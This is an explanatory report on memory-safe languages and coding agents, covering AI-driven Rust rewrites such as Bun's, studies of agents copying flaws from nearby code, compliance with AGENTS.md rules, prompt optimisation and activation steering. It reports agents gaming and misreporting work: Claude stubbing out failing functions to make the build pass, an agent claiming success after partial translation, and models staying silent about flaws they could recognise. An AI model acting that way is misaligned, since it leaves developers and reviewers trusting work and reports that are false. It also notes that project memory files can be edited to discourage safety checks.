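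An AI-assisted search found much the same mixture of bugs in established Rust projects, according to a message published by Openwall (2026). The search kept only the bugs it could reproduce by running the code. They included panics that an attacker can trigger with malformed input, extreme slowdowns caused by certain inputs, ordinary logic errors, and numbers truncated before they reached unsafe code. Six of the bugs were in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

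SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Microsoft's Weston, who recommends using AI to convert old code to Rust, also urges security teams to formally verify, with mathematical proof, the logic at their most important boundaries. Someone must still specify what that logic should do.

### When an agent writes the Rust

Agents already write a good deal of Rust. Amplifying's *Rust Coding Agents*, an index still under development, found signs of an agent in 22.2% of the pull requests (proposed changes) in public Rust projects during its May 2026 window. The true share is probably higher because some agents leave no signs.

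An agent could cancel Rust's safety benefits by putting all its code in unsafe blocks. Studies of translation from C are a good test of this, because C code is full of raw pointers and the easiest translation keeps them. C2Rust, a rule-based tool that uses no language model, keeps the raw pointers. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes the US defense research agency's program to automate translation into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write.

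*ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translated 24 C programs into Rust, most of them between 1,000 and 4,000 lines long. The system gives coding agents one function at a time, and a separate agent removes unsafe code at the end. Every translation compiled, and 22 of the 24 passed their tests. On average, 0.06% of the lines were unsafe when experts had designed the Rust interfaces, and 0.11% when a model had.

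Keeping unsafe blocks rare doesn't seem to require an elaborate system. *AdaTrans* (2026) compared a translator that repairs its own errors with a model that received no examples. Unsafe blocks appeared in 1.19% of the translator's working programs and 1.05% of the model's.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes an Intel tool that prevents a model from using unsafe Rust. The tool puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of each file and asks the model to try again whenever the code doesn't compile. The model can't delete that line, as an agent with access to the files could, because ordinary software decides where the model's code goes and runs the compiler. Intel's researchers used the tool to translate about 112,000 lines of C from a command-line version of Git. It processed some 4,600 functions and data structures at about 55 cents each, and no piece failed to compile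 more than four times in a row.

The largest example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic acquired in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude at once to convert about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. About 4% of the Rust code was in unsafe blocks, the same share as on Android. Version 1.4, the first stable release since the rewrite, has come out (Willison, 2026).

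| Source | Who or what wrote the Rust | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| Farrukh and colleagues | C2Rust | 69.6% of lines |
| Farrukh and colleagues | agents, one function at a time | 0.06% or 0.11% of lines |
| *AdaTrans* | C2Rust | 97.94% of lines |
| *AdaTrans* | model with automatic repair | less than 0.1% of lines |
| Arvinte and Cornelius | model, with unsafe code forbidden | none |
| Sumner | agents, converting Bun from Zig | about 4% of lines |

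Bun's figure is higher partly because it relies on large C and C++ libraries, which Rust can call only through unsafe code. Of its unsafe blocks, 78% are a single line, such as one call into a library. Sumner also wanted a close copy of the Zig code first and planned to clean it up later. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents' written instructions prohibited using raw pointers just to silence the compiler.

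The bounds checks soon proved useful. Bun's developers had compiled the Zig code for macOS and Linux with such checks switched off. The agents copied an indexing mistake from that code into the Rust version, where a wrong constant made the mistake much easier to trigger. The Rust program panicked instead of writing past the end of the array. The crash still affected users and is one of the 19 known regressions that the rewrite introduced and the team fixed.

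Agents that can't get code to compile sometimes leave parts of it out. When Sumner asked for all of Bun's components to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions to stop it. Farrukh and colleagues found that an agent working without their system reported success after translating only 64.4% of the functions and 3% of the test cases. Intel's Git translation compiled without any unsafe code, but it lacked several file operations and crashed on commands such as `git blame`. A developer working with an agent got that command and the official benchmark running in about eight hours, for $6.50 in model fees. The compiler guaranteed memory safety in all this code, but someone still had to test whether the code worked.

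A low share of unsafe lines can also make code look safer than it is. In one case from Bun, Rust code called libuv, a C library, to close a connection and passed it the address of a block of memory. libuv finishes closing the connection later, but Rust freed the block as soon as the function moved on, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled, and the excerpt Sumner published shows no unsafe block at the faulty call. The function for closing connections had a hidden precondition that the block must outlive the call, so it wasn't a safe abstraction in Kern's sense. A second instance of Claude, which was given only the change and told to look for faults, caught the bug before it was merged.

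Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated in May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. Its first priority, however, was repairing functions that Rust treats as safe but that can still corrupt memory. Those repairs don't lower the count of unsafe blocks.

So someone has to review the abstractions, and agents can do part of that work. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) tested them as auditors of Rust code that connects to C and C++ libraries. Repeated audits of the same code found only some of the same bugs, and several audits together found more than any single one. A project that replaces Kern's human experts with agents would therefore need more than one clean audit before trusting a module.

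None of these experiments tested how an agent given a type like TrustedSqlString responds when a query won't compile. The low rates of unsafe code suggest that it would usually pass the value separately, as intended. But an agent under pressure to finish might instead build the table of one-character constants that Kern's colleagues would be embarrassed to write, and a search for the word "unsafe" wouldn't find it.

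## What coding agents write, and how the surrounding code changes it

An agent that extends an existing C program reads some of the project's code, writes more, and can call any function in the library, including strcpy. It gets no help from a type like TrustedSqlString. The safety of the result depends on the model, but a recent experiment found that it also depends heavily on the code the agent reads first.

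### How much agents write and how much people read

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy flaws from the surrounding code. They say this matters because agents write 75% of Google's new code and 68% of professional developers use agents every day.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. "AI-generated" is a wider category than agent-written, since it can include single lines that a programmer accepted while typing. But Pichai also described Google's engineers as supervising autonomous teams of agents rather than prompting a model piece by piece.

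The second figure comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a company that sells programming tools. Between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily. The share using Claude Code had risen from 18% in January to 39%. JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted the answers to correct for factors including respondents' familiarity with its products.

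Neither figure measures how much of this code people read. Sun and colleagues write that reviewing it is becoming largely infeasible, but the only work they cite in that sentence is *Professional software developers don't vibe, they control*, whose title suggests otherwise.

The best evidence that people read less is in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which analyzed pull requests in open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 if a pull request showed signs of AI use, and 46% as many if it didn't. Longer pull requests lower this rate even if reviewers spend as much effort on each one as before, but the measure is still suitable because each line then gets less attention.

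In the same analysis, the share of pull requests that got a formal review from someone other than the author was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may have caused it.

In popular GitHub projects, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Agents alone reviewed most of the rest. People took part in the recorded reviews of 5,350 of the 33,596 pull requests (16%), though maintainers may have read others without commenting. Reviewed pull requests received only two or three comments on average.

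Other measures are harder to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects typically merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month it covers, which could mean that reviews were lighter or that the changes were easier. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, and interprets this as more active engagement by reviewers. That conclusion is doubtful if the count includes comments by agents, which wrote 72% of the review comments examined in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*.

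Many agent-written changes in public projects get no recorded human review, and reviewers in at least one field comment far less per line than they used to. The evidence does not show that review has collapsed, and companies such as Google may work differently.

### How often the code is vulnerable

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, put agents in situations where human programmers had made a security mistake. They started from 4,993 recorded flaws in open-source C and C++ programs and searched each project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. They confirmed each change by testing the versions before and after it with an input that triggers the flaw. Further filtering left 105 memory-safety tasks from 41 projects.

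In each task, the agent receives the project as it was just before the faulty change, along with a description of what to add. The description is about 200 words long and doesn't mention security. The projects average about 555,000 lines of code, and the original programmers changed 42.5 lines on average.

A solution is correct if it behaves like the human version in the project's own tests. It is secure if the prepared input doesn't reproduce the old flaw and a static checker, Semgrep, reports no new one. The best combination, the research harness SWE-agent with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code in 25 of 105 tasks (23.8%). Another 24 of its solutions were correct but had the old flaw or a warning from Semgrep. Across all 15 combinations of three harnesses and five models, an average of 11.6% of solutions were both correct and secure.

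These results don't show that agents write worse code than people. A human programmer introduced a vulnerability in each of these tasks, so the human score is zero by design. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming. More than half of the best agent's attempts failed because the code didn't work, so newer models would probably score higher.

Only about seven of the tasks involve unchecked copies, the category in which MITRE puts strcpy's overflows. Agents reproduced the flaw in about a third of their attempts at these tasks, compared with about 10% for overflows of buffers allocated while the program runs, which make up nearly half the tasks. Seven tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but the results give no sign that agents had learned to avoid unchecked copies.

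How often models choose strcpy, strncpy or strlcpy remains unclear. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) comes closest to an answer. Ten models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, wrote small C and C++ programs from 84 descriptions, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt that called the model good at writing secure code. Static checkers then examined the programs but sorted their warnings by type of flaw rather than by function.

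Several of those types also appeared in the OpenBSD audit. Across all the programs, one checker reported 29 cases of a missing or misplaced terminator, which a misused strncpy can cause. Another reported six uses of sizeof on a pointer, the mistake in the "Hey Wor" call. It also reported 59 unchecked copies under the neutral prompt and 68 under the security prompt. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the counts are evidence that earlier models repeated programmers' old mistakes, but they don't measure how often current agents do.

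Code written in languages with bounds checks can still have other flaws. In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had nine models from 2024 and early 2025 write browser extensions from 140 descriptions. The prompt asked for extensions that work "correctly and securely", but a static checker flagged flaws in 18% to 50% of them, depending on the model. The most common flaw exposed cookies, browsing history or bookmarks to untrusted code. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether attackers could exploit the flaws or whether the extensions worked.

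### The same task beside safe and unsafe code

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested newer models, released between July and September 2026. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Their main measure was the secure pass rate, the share of solutions that pass both a functionality check and the security tests.

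The first experiment used 20 known memory flaws from real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed the code around each flaw and left a placeholder. The agent received the project, the location of the placeholder and a short description of what the missing code should do. It could search the project, edit files and build the program.

Each task came in two versions that differed only in similar code elsewhere in the project. That code had the right safeguard, such as a bounds check, in one version but not in the other. One of the two was the original project, and the researchers made the other by editing the similar code.

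Such an edit could have changed the result in unintended ways. The researchers therefore put the original flawed code into the gap in both versions and ran a known exploit, then did the same with the official fix. In both versions, the exploit worked against the flawed code and failed against the fix.

Every model attempted every task five times, for 100 attempts per version. GPT-5.6 Sol had a secure pass rate of 91% beside safe code and 42% beside unsafe code. This difference of 49 percentage points was the largest among the five models. The smallest was 25 points, and the average was 35.4.

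One of the tasks comes from OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards. The missing code has to build a file's path by copying the path of its parent directory and appending a two-byte number. The following version is slightly simplified:

```
p = &file->path;
*p = profile->df_info->file->path;              /* copy the parent's path */
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)             /* is there room for two more? */
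        return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
p->value[p->len++] = (u8) (file->id / 256);     /* append the first byte */
p->value[p->len++] = (u8) (file->id % 256);     /* append the second byte */
```

The array `value` has a fixed size, and `len` counts the bytes in use. Without the check, a long parent path makes the last two lines write past the end of the array. This is much the same bug as appending `.foorc` to a home directory path that is too long.

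OpenSC has another file that does the same job for a different type of card. GPT-5.6 Sol found that file in both versions of the project and copied its logic into the gap. In the safe version, the copy included the check, and the exploit failed. In the unsafe version, neither the file nor the copy had the check, and the program crashed. The model had described the code it was copying as "matching the requested SetCOS behavior", which was accurate except that the code also contained the overflow.

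### How far the C results reach

The researchers selected tasks in which copying was possible. An automatic search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of 804 candidate flaws. They reviewed about 50 of those by hand and kept 20. For most candidates, then, the agent would have had no close example to copy, so the 35-point average would not apply. The 20 tasks also come from only five projects, and 16 are from FFmpeg, Ghostscript and OpenSC.

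The tests were lenient. A solution counted as functional if the project still built, and as secure if one prepared input didn't crash it. Code that does the wrong thing or contains a different flaw can pass both tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% is nearly four times the score of the best agent in SecureVibeBench, but that agent had to make larger changes and pass the project's own tests, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Both versions of each task used the same build and exploit, so the leniency affects the difference between their rates less than it affects the rates themselves.

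The models may also have seen these public projects during training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its attempts, but failed because the test machines had no network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original in 64% of its reasoning records. Memory of the official code could have raised the secure pass rate in both versions, but the models still copied unsafe examples.

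### When the agent doesn't need the other code

The second experiment used 96 tasks in which an agent writes a small web application from scratch. The tasks cover 24 applications, each in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust. One application stores text templates and lets users import a template from a file on the server. If the application doesn't restrict the file's location, an attacker can read files outside the intended directory.

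The agent worked either alone or in a project with up to five finished applications in neighboring directories. Its task didn't depend on these applications, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each application, both of which worked correctly. They ran each task three times per model, checked the resulting code with functionality tests and then attacked it.

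The table shows how many percentage points the secure pass rate changed compared with an agent working without neighbors. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages and gaps.

| Model | Insecure neighbors | Secure neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | -4.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | -2.1 | about +2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about -3.5 | +9.0 |
| Average | -3.4 | +4.4 |

The average difference between secure and insecure neighbors was 7.8 points, less than a quarter of the difference in the C tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when their task requires them to study the existing code. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in language, task size and method of testing for flaws.

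Agents mainly copied flaws that fitted the task. When the flaws in the neighboring code were of kinds the new application couldn't have, the secure pass rate changed little and in no consistent direction. Careless code in a project therefore seems to do harm where it gives the agent a bad example of the particular operation, rather than lowering the quality of everything the agent writes there.

The researchers also introduced one kind of flaw at a time into the surrounding code. The largest increases were in badly protected passwords and other credentials, access to files outside the intended directory, and cross-site scripting. SQL injection was not among them, possibly because passing values separately from the query is now the normal way to write database code, so models do it regardless of the surrounding code. The study didn't test this explanation.

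### What instructions changed

In the main comparisons of both experiments, the prompt contained only the task. In the tests with particular kinds of flaw, the prompt also included an instruction to follow the style of the existing applications. To measure the effect of such instructions, Sun and colleagues compared three short additions to the prompt: an instruction to follow the project's structure and style, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, and a general reminder to follow best practices for security.

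In the C tasks, all three changed the difference between safe and unsafe surroundings, and none removed it.

| Addition to the prompt | Difference in secure pass rate, across the five models |
|---|---|
| nothing | 25 to 49 points |
| follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| be careful with existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

Asking an agent to match the existing style in an old C project makes it more likely to omit the checks that the existing code omits, though the request is ordinary and often sensible. In the web tasks, the same request doubled the harm from insecure neighboring code for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighboring code for all three models.

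The warning about existing code apparently made the agents rely less on all of it, good or bad, although its wording suggests a more selective effect. In the web tasks, compared with no instruction, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighboring code, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code compared with the instruction to follow the existing style. A project that has spent years cleaning up its code could therefore lose some of the advantage by warning agents not to trust it.

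The general reminder substantially improved the web applications that agents wrote without surrounding code, but agents still did worse with insecure surrounding code than with none. In the C tasks, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate to 100% when the code in other files was safe, but only to 68% when it was unsafe.

### Agents' reviews of their own code

A model might copy a flaw because it doesn't know that the code is dangerous. To test this, the researchers took vulnerable C solutions by three of the models and made two copies of each conversation. In one copy, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way.

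| Answer | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the flaw | 75.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| Cited a similar unsafe place in the project | 78.8% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

An answer counted as naming the flaw only if it identified the specific bug. So the agents could usually recognize the mistake but hadn't applied that knowledge while writing. They rarely mentioned the flaw unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in its final message in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

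A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, but here the explanations agree with the experiment, which didn't rely on them. Changing only the similar code had a large effect.

The review result suggests that having the agent check its code before it finishes would be an easy improvement. As a rough illustration, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58 of its 100 attempts when the surrounding code was unsafe. If a review caught 69.9% of those failures and the agent repaired them all correctly, about 17 would remain, compared with nine when the surrounding code was safe.

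That estimate is optimistic. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't one of the three models that answered the review question, and nobody tested whether the agents could repair what they found. The researchers also asked only about code they knew was vulnerable. An agent that finds fault with everything would have scored well, so the result doesn't show how often a review would flag safe code as vulnerable.

### What happens over many changes

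Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a template for the next one. Their experiments cover a single step, but the numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a simple estimate of where such a cycle would lead. Let x be the share of a project's similar code that is secure, and treat the two versions in the experiment as x = 0 and x = 1. If the effect grows in a straight line between them, then:

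```
secure share of new code = 0.42 + 0.49x
```

The new code is as secure as the existing code when x = 0.42 / 0.51, or about 0.82. In a project below that level, the agent's code is on average more secure than the existing code, so the project improves as the agent adds to it. A project above that level slowly declines toward 82%, because the agent's code is on average less secure than the code already there.

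On these assumptions, the cycle would degrade a project only up to a point, and it would improve a badly written one. But a project wouldn't stay clean after its developers fixed every instance of a flaw, because about 9% of the new code would have the flaw again, and agents would copy it in later changes.

The straight line is a guess, and the calculation treats every failed attempt as a vulnerability that someone merges and nobody later fixes. A different model or set of tasks would give a different level. Still, as long as an agent sometimes fails even when the surrounding code is all safe, good examples alone can't keep a project free of a bug class. The Linux kernel's developers had the same problem with the new strlcpy call in bcachefs. They solved it by deleting the function, so contributors could no longer call it, whatever examples they had seen.

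### From safe examples to safe functions

When a project replaces every strcpy with strlcpy, it also replaces the examples that agents read. The C results suggest that this would make new code safer, but that is an extrapolation. In the experiment, the agent had the same functions available in both versions of a project, and only the code that used them differed. Nobody tested whether an agent picks a safer function because the library provides one.

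The OpenSC task suggests that providing a ready-made function may not be enough. In the run with safe examples, the model's search results included two calls to `sc_append_file_id`. Judging by its name and arguments, this function appends a file's number to a path, which is half of what the task required. Instead of using it, the model copied a close example, the longer block that does the work by hand. The copied block was safe, and this is only a single run.

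The effect may also differ in size for strings. An agent has to read OpenSC's code to learn how the project represents a path, but it can call strcpy without reading any of that code because it has seen the function many times in training. In that respect, copying a string is more like the web tasks, where the agents could manage without the existing code and the surrounding code mattered much less.

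Copying also works better for some safeguards than for others. An agent that imitates a correct strlcpy call can still produce a wrong one:

```
char path[1024];
strlcpy(path, dir, sizeof(path));            /* in the example: 1,024 bytes */

void set_path(char *path, const char *dir)
{
        strlcpy(path, dir, sizeof(path));    /* in the copy: 8 bytes */
}
```

The two calls are identical, but `path` is a pointer in the second function, and Clang's warning for `strlcpy` doesn't catch this `sizeof` mistake. An agent could also copy a call that ignores the return value, so the new code wouldn't detect truncated file names. Both bugs can occur even though the project has been fully converted and the new code matches the existing code.

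A database query that takes a TrustedSqlString avoids this weakness because the program won't compile if an agent copies the query and joins a user's text to it. So the more a safe function leaves to its caller, the more a project depends on agents understanding the examples they copy. In this experiment, agents often followed an example even when they could see what was wrong with it.

A direct test would keep the examples the same and change which functions are available. Researchers could give agents identical C tasks in a project that offers only strcpy, one that also offers strlcpy, and one where strcpy no longer compiles. Comparing the results would separate the effect of adding a safer function from the effect of removing the unsafe one.

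## Telling agents to use safe functions

The easiest way to change what an agent writes is to give it an instruction. A project that wants no new calls to strcpy can add the line "never use strcpy" to a text file, without converting any code. An instruction is also the weakest kind of default, because the program still compiles if the agent ignores it, whereas a call to a deleted function breaks the build.

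### How a written rule reaches the model

Developers usually keep such rules in a file in the project's main directory, called AGENTS.md for most harnesses and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. More than 60,000 public projects have one, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). At the start of each session, the harness copies the file into the model's context, all the text the model works from. A system prompt is also part of the context, but it usually comes from whoever runs the harness and applies to every project.

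The model then writes code in small pieces. For each piece, it computes the probability of every possible continuation and picks one. Everything in the context affects those probabilities, so the rule makes strcpy less likely, but an old source file full of strcpy calls can make it more likely again. Loading the rule does not make the harness check the finished code against it. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) points out that Anthropic describes the file as context, not as enforced configuration. Anyone who can change a project file can also add a line that discourages safety checks.

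Cisco's *Prioritize Safe Memory and String Functions in C/C++* is part of CodeGuard, a set of security rules for agents that Cisco released in October 2025 and later donated to the Coalition for Secure AI. The rule, as copied on the website Glama, bans `gets`, advises against `strcpy` and lists safer alternatives. In Cisco's own test of the whole set, with 2,717 prompts in nine languages, warnings from static checkers fell from 415 without the rules to 264 with them, a drop of 36%.

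### How often agents follow written rules

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents obey a rule that takes no skill to follow. They added one line to the project files of 86 Python tasks, requiring the comment `# @tracked` in every function the agent added or changed. They worded the rule four ways and ran each task three times with each wording. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every such function had the comment.

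| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment ..." | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| the same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify ..." | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Never add or modify ... without ..." | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Even with the best wording, Claude Opus 5 left out the required comment at least once in more than a fifth of its sessions. A developer who writes "never use strcpy" is using the form that Claude Sonnet 5 followed least often. But the experiment used "never" in a rule that required adding a comment, and a plain ban may be easier to follow. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one rule, with one sentence per wording.

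Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents with models from 2025 on 138 tasks and concluded that the agents followed the instructions in project files well. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of real project files with 6,541 changes that agents made while those files were in force. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but followed some consistently and others never. That split is partly due to small samples, since half of the rules had three or fewer changes to check, and about a quarter had only one, which can only give a compliance rate of 0% or 100%.

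A rule has no effect if the agent never reads it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether four agents followed open-source projects' rules for AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the rule in the prompt made some agents more likely to disclose that AI had written the code, but it did little to make agents refuse work when the rule required it. Only GPT-5.5 ever refused, in at most 10% of runs.

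### Searching for a better system prompt

Developers can also test different instructions and keep those that work. Einstein, Liu and colleagues automated this for system prompts in *SecureForge* (2026). To measure what a plain request for security achieves, they first gave leading models from early 2026 a set of 250 ordinary programming requests, asked for secure production code and pointed to the weaknesses they would test for. The static checker Semgrep still flagged 23% of the programs. In 12.7% of cases, the program had a flaw and passed its functional tests.

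SecureForge first looks for ordinary requests that lead to flawed code. For each of the 25 types of flaw on MITRE's list, a model writes realistic programming requests, and a filter removes any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities. The model under test answers each request several times. SecureForge keeps the requests whose answers Semgrep flags.

It then turns these requests into a larger and more varied collection. A model rewrites a request as a different task that needs the same skills, and SecureForge estimates how often each version produces flawed code. It decides at random whether to continue from the new version:

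```
chance of moving to the new request = min(1, f(new) / f(old))
```

Here f is the share of answers with a flaw. If the old request leads to flawed code 40% of the time and the new one 20%, the search moves to the new request half the time. It therefore passes through many tasks but spends most of its time on those where the model often fails. This search was up to twice as successful at finding new failing requests as repeatedly rephrasing the original one.

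In the last step, SecureForge runs the model on the collected requests and gives Semgrep's findings, with line numbers, to GPT-5.4, which revises the system prompt to prevent them. The most successful versions go through further rounds of testing and revision.

On new requests, the optimized prompts reduced the rate of flawed code by up to 48%, and about as many programs passed their tests as before. They also improved the results on 203 tasks that came from real conversations between developers and agents and had not been used in the search. Einstein and colleagues then had the model try again when Semgrep rejected an answer as flawed. After a few attempts, the optimized prompt left fewer flawed programs than the ordinary prompts did after 30.

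Semgrep both guided the search and measured the result, so some of the improvement may come from code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being safer. The experiments covered only single answers in Python, a language that already prevents most memory errors. A prompt tuned for one model may not help another, so each new model needs its own search. Einstein and colleagues put the cost at about $150 per model, although the 50 million tokens they report would cost $750 at the price they give. Either amount is small for a company that runs agents every day.

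### Rules from an agent's own failures

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents learn from security mistakes. It tested Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same fairly small open model, Qwen3.6. When the agents saw the security tests that their code had failed, they fixed 85.7% of the flaws. But in a new session, they introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never encountered it (27.5%). No agent had saved the lesson in its project file without being asked. Notes written on request helped with variants of the same task but much less with other tasks.

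They then added different texts to the prompt, some of them from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for programmers. The table shows how often the agents produced code that worked but had the flaw.

| Text added to the prompt | Runs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| nothing | 27.5% |
| a one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| all 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
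| the relevant principle, restated for the class of code | 16.7% |
| guidance written for the particular task | 6.9% |
| a description of the correct fix | 8.1% |

Only the last three texts made a reliable difference. The short reminder did little here, although a similar one clearly helped newer models in Sun and colleagues' web tasks. OWASP's principles directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 later tasks, but the agents didn't apply these general principles to the code they were writing, so missing knowledge doesn't explain most of the failures.

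PRECEPT automates the restating. It starts with published principles and adds, where needed, the situation in which a principle applies, the check that the code must make there, and the behavior that must remain allowed. The agent then works through 507 training tasks with these principles, and PRECEPT looks for the cause of each failure. The principle may be missing, the agent may not have opened it, or the check may be too weak or so strict that the program rejects valid input.

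A model drafts each revision of a principle to cover a whole class of code, without details from any one task. PRECEPT keeps the revision only if results improve in new runs and the agent still produces about as many working programs as it does without the principles. One principle concerned websites that redirect a visitor to another address. The agent's program accepted any address under the principle's original wording. A revised version added a check, but the check accepted `//evil.com` and had to be revised again.

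With PRECEPT, the secure pass rate on 129 new tasks rose from 36.9–41.7% to 47.8–50.6%, depending on the agent. About half of the attempts produced no working program, with or without PRECEPT. Among working programs, the secure share rose from about 80% to at least 97%.

One learned principle, which recommended a Python function for filling in text templates, was too broad. Codex also used the function on templates with double braces, where it turned `Hello, {{name}}!` into `Hello, {Alice}!`. Principles learned from Python tasks also did harm in other languages. In C++, the share of working programs fell from 80% to 70%, although there were only eight C++ tasks.

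PRECEPT made no measurable difference when Codex added features to existing Python projects. Under every condition, at most 13.5% of the working code was secure. These sessions were much longer, with a median of 108 tool calls instead of nine, and the principles made up only 0.11% of the text the model processed. Guo and colleagues examined 30 tasks in which the code worked but was insecure. Codex never opened a principle in ten of them, and it returned to one after its first edit in only four of the others. About half of the 30 tasks also required knowing how the particular project enforces security.

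Building the principles took between 35,600 and 46,400 runs per agent, and using them roughly doubled the text the model processed for each task. That is a lot of computation for a method that has so far worked only on short exercises.

### Changing the model's calculations

Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, intervened in the model's calculations without changing the prompt. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Lu and colleagues assembled 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The programs in each pair did the same job but differed in one cryptographic choice, such as using the secure hash function SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1.

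For each pair, they subtracted the average activations of the unsafe program from those of the safe one. They scaled the differences to equal length and calculated a single direction that most of them shared. While the model wrote new code, they added this direction to its activations at one layer:

```
new activations = old activations + strength × spread × direction
```

The spread measures how much the activations normally vary in that model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stayed the same. The table gives the percentages without this steering and with it at a strength of 1. Code counts as valid if it parses or compiles and makes the required library calls, a weaker test than running it.

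| Model | Safe choice | Valid code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62.1 → 77.1 | 72.7 → 69.5 | 47.5 → 57.2 |
| CodeGemma | 46.3 → 56.7 | 37.9 → 39.3 | 21.3 → 26.5 |
| Qwen | 56.2 → 67.0 | 74.7 → 72.0 | 44.8 → 50.5 |
| Qwen-Coder | 64.2 → 69.5 | 73.8 → 72.2 | 50.6 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek | 61.9 → 68.7 | 89.1 → 86.9 | 55.8 → 60.9 |

The share of safe choices rose by 5.3 to 15 percentage points. The share of valid code fell by about two to three points in four models and rose slightly in CodeGemma. Doubling the strength reduced the share of code that was both safe and valid in four of the five models.

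The direction also raised safe choices by 3.9 to 13.2 points for types of misuse that Lu and colleagues had left out when calculating it. A similar direction might therefore exist for C string functions, but nobody has looked for one. All five models are small and open. The method needs access to a model's activations, so developers who use a model through a company's online service can't apply it themselves. Like a written rule, it makes safe choices more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and even the best steered model made an unsafe choice in almost a quarter of its programs.

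### What long lists of rules cost

Giving an agent many requirements can make its code less likely to work. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested this in *Constraint Decay*, where agents wrote the server side of web applications in eight frameworks. They built from scratch in 80 tasks and added a feature in 20. The requirements specified the program's architecture, its database and the library for accessing it. Capable agents scored an average of 30 percentage points lower on the functional tests with the most detailed specification than with the loosest.

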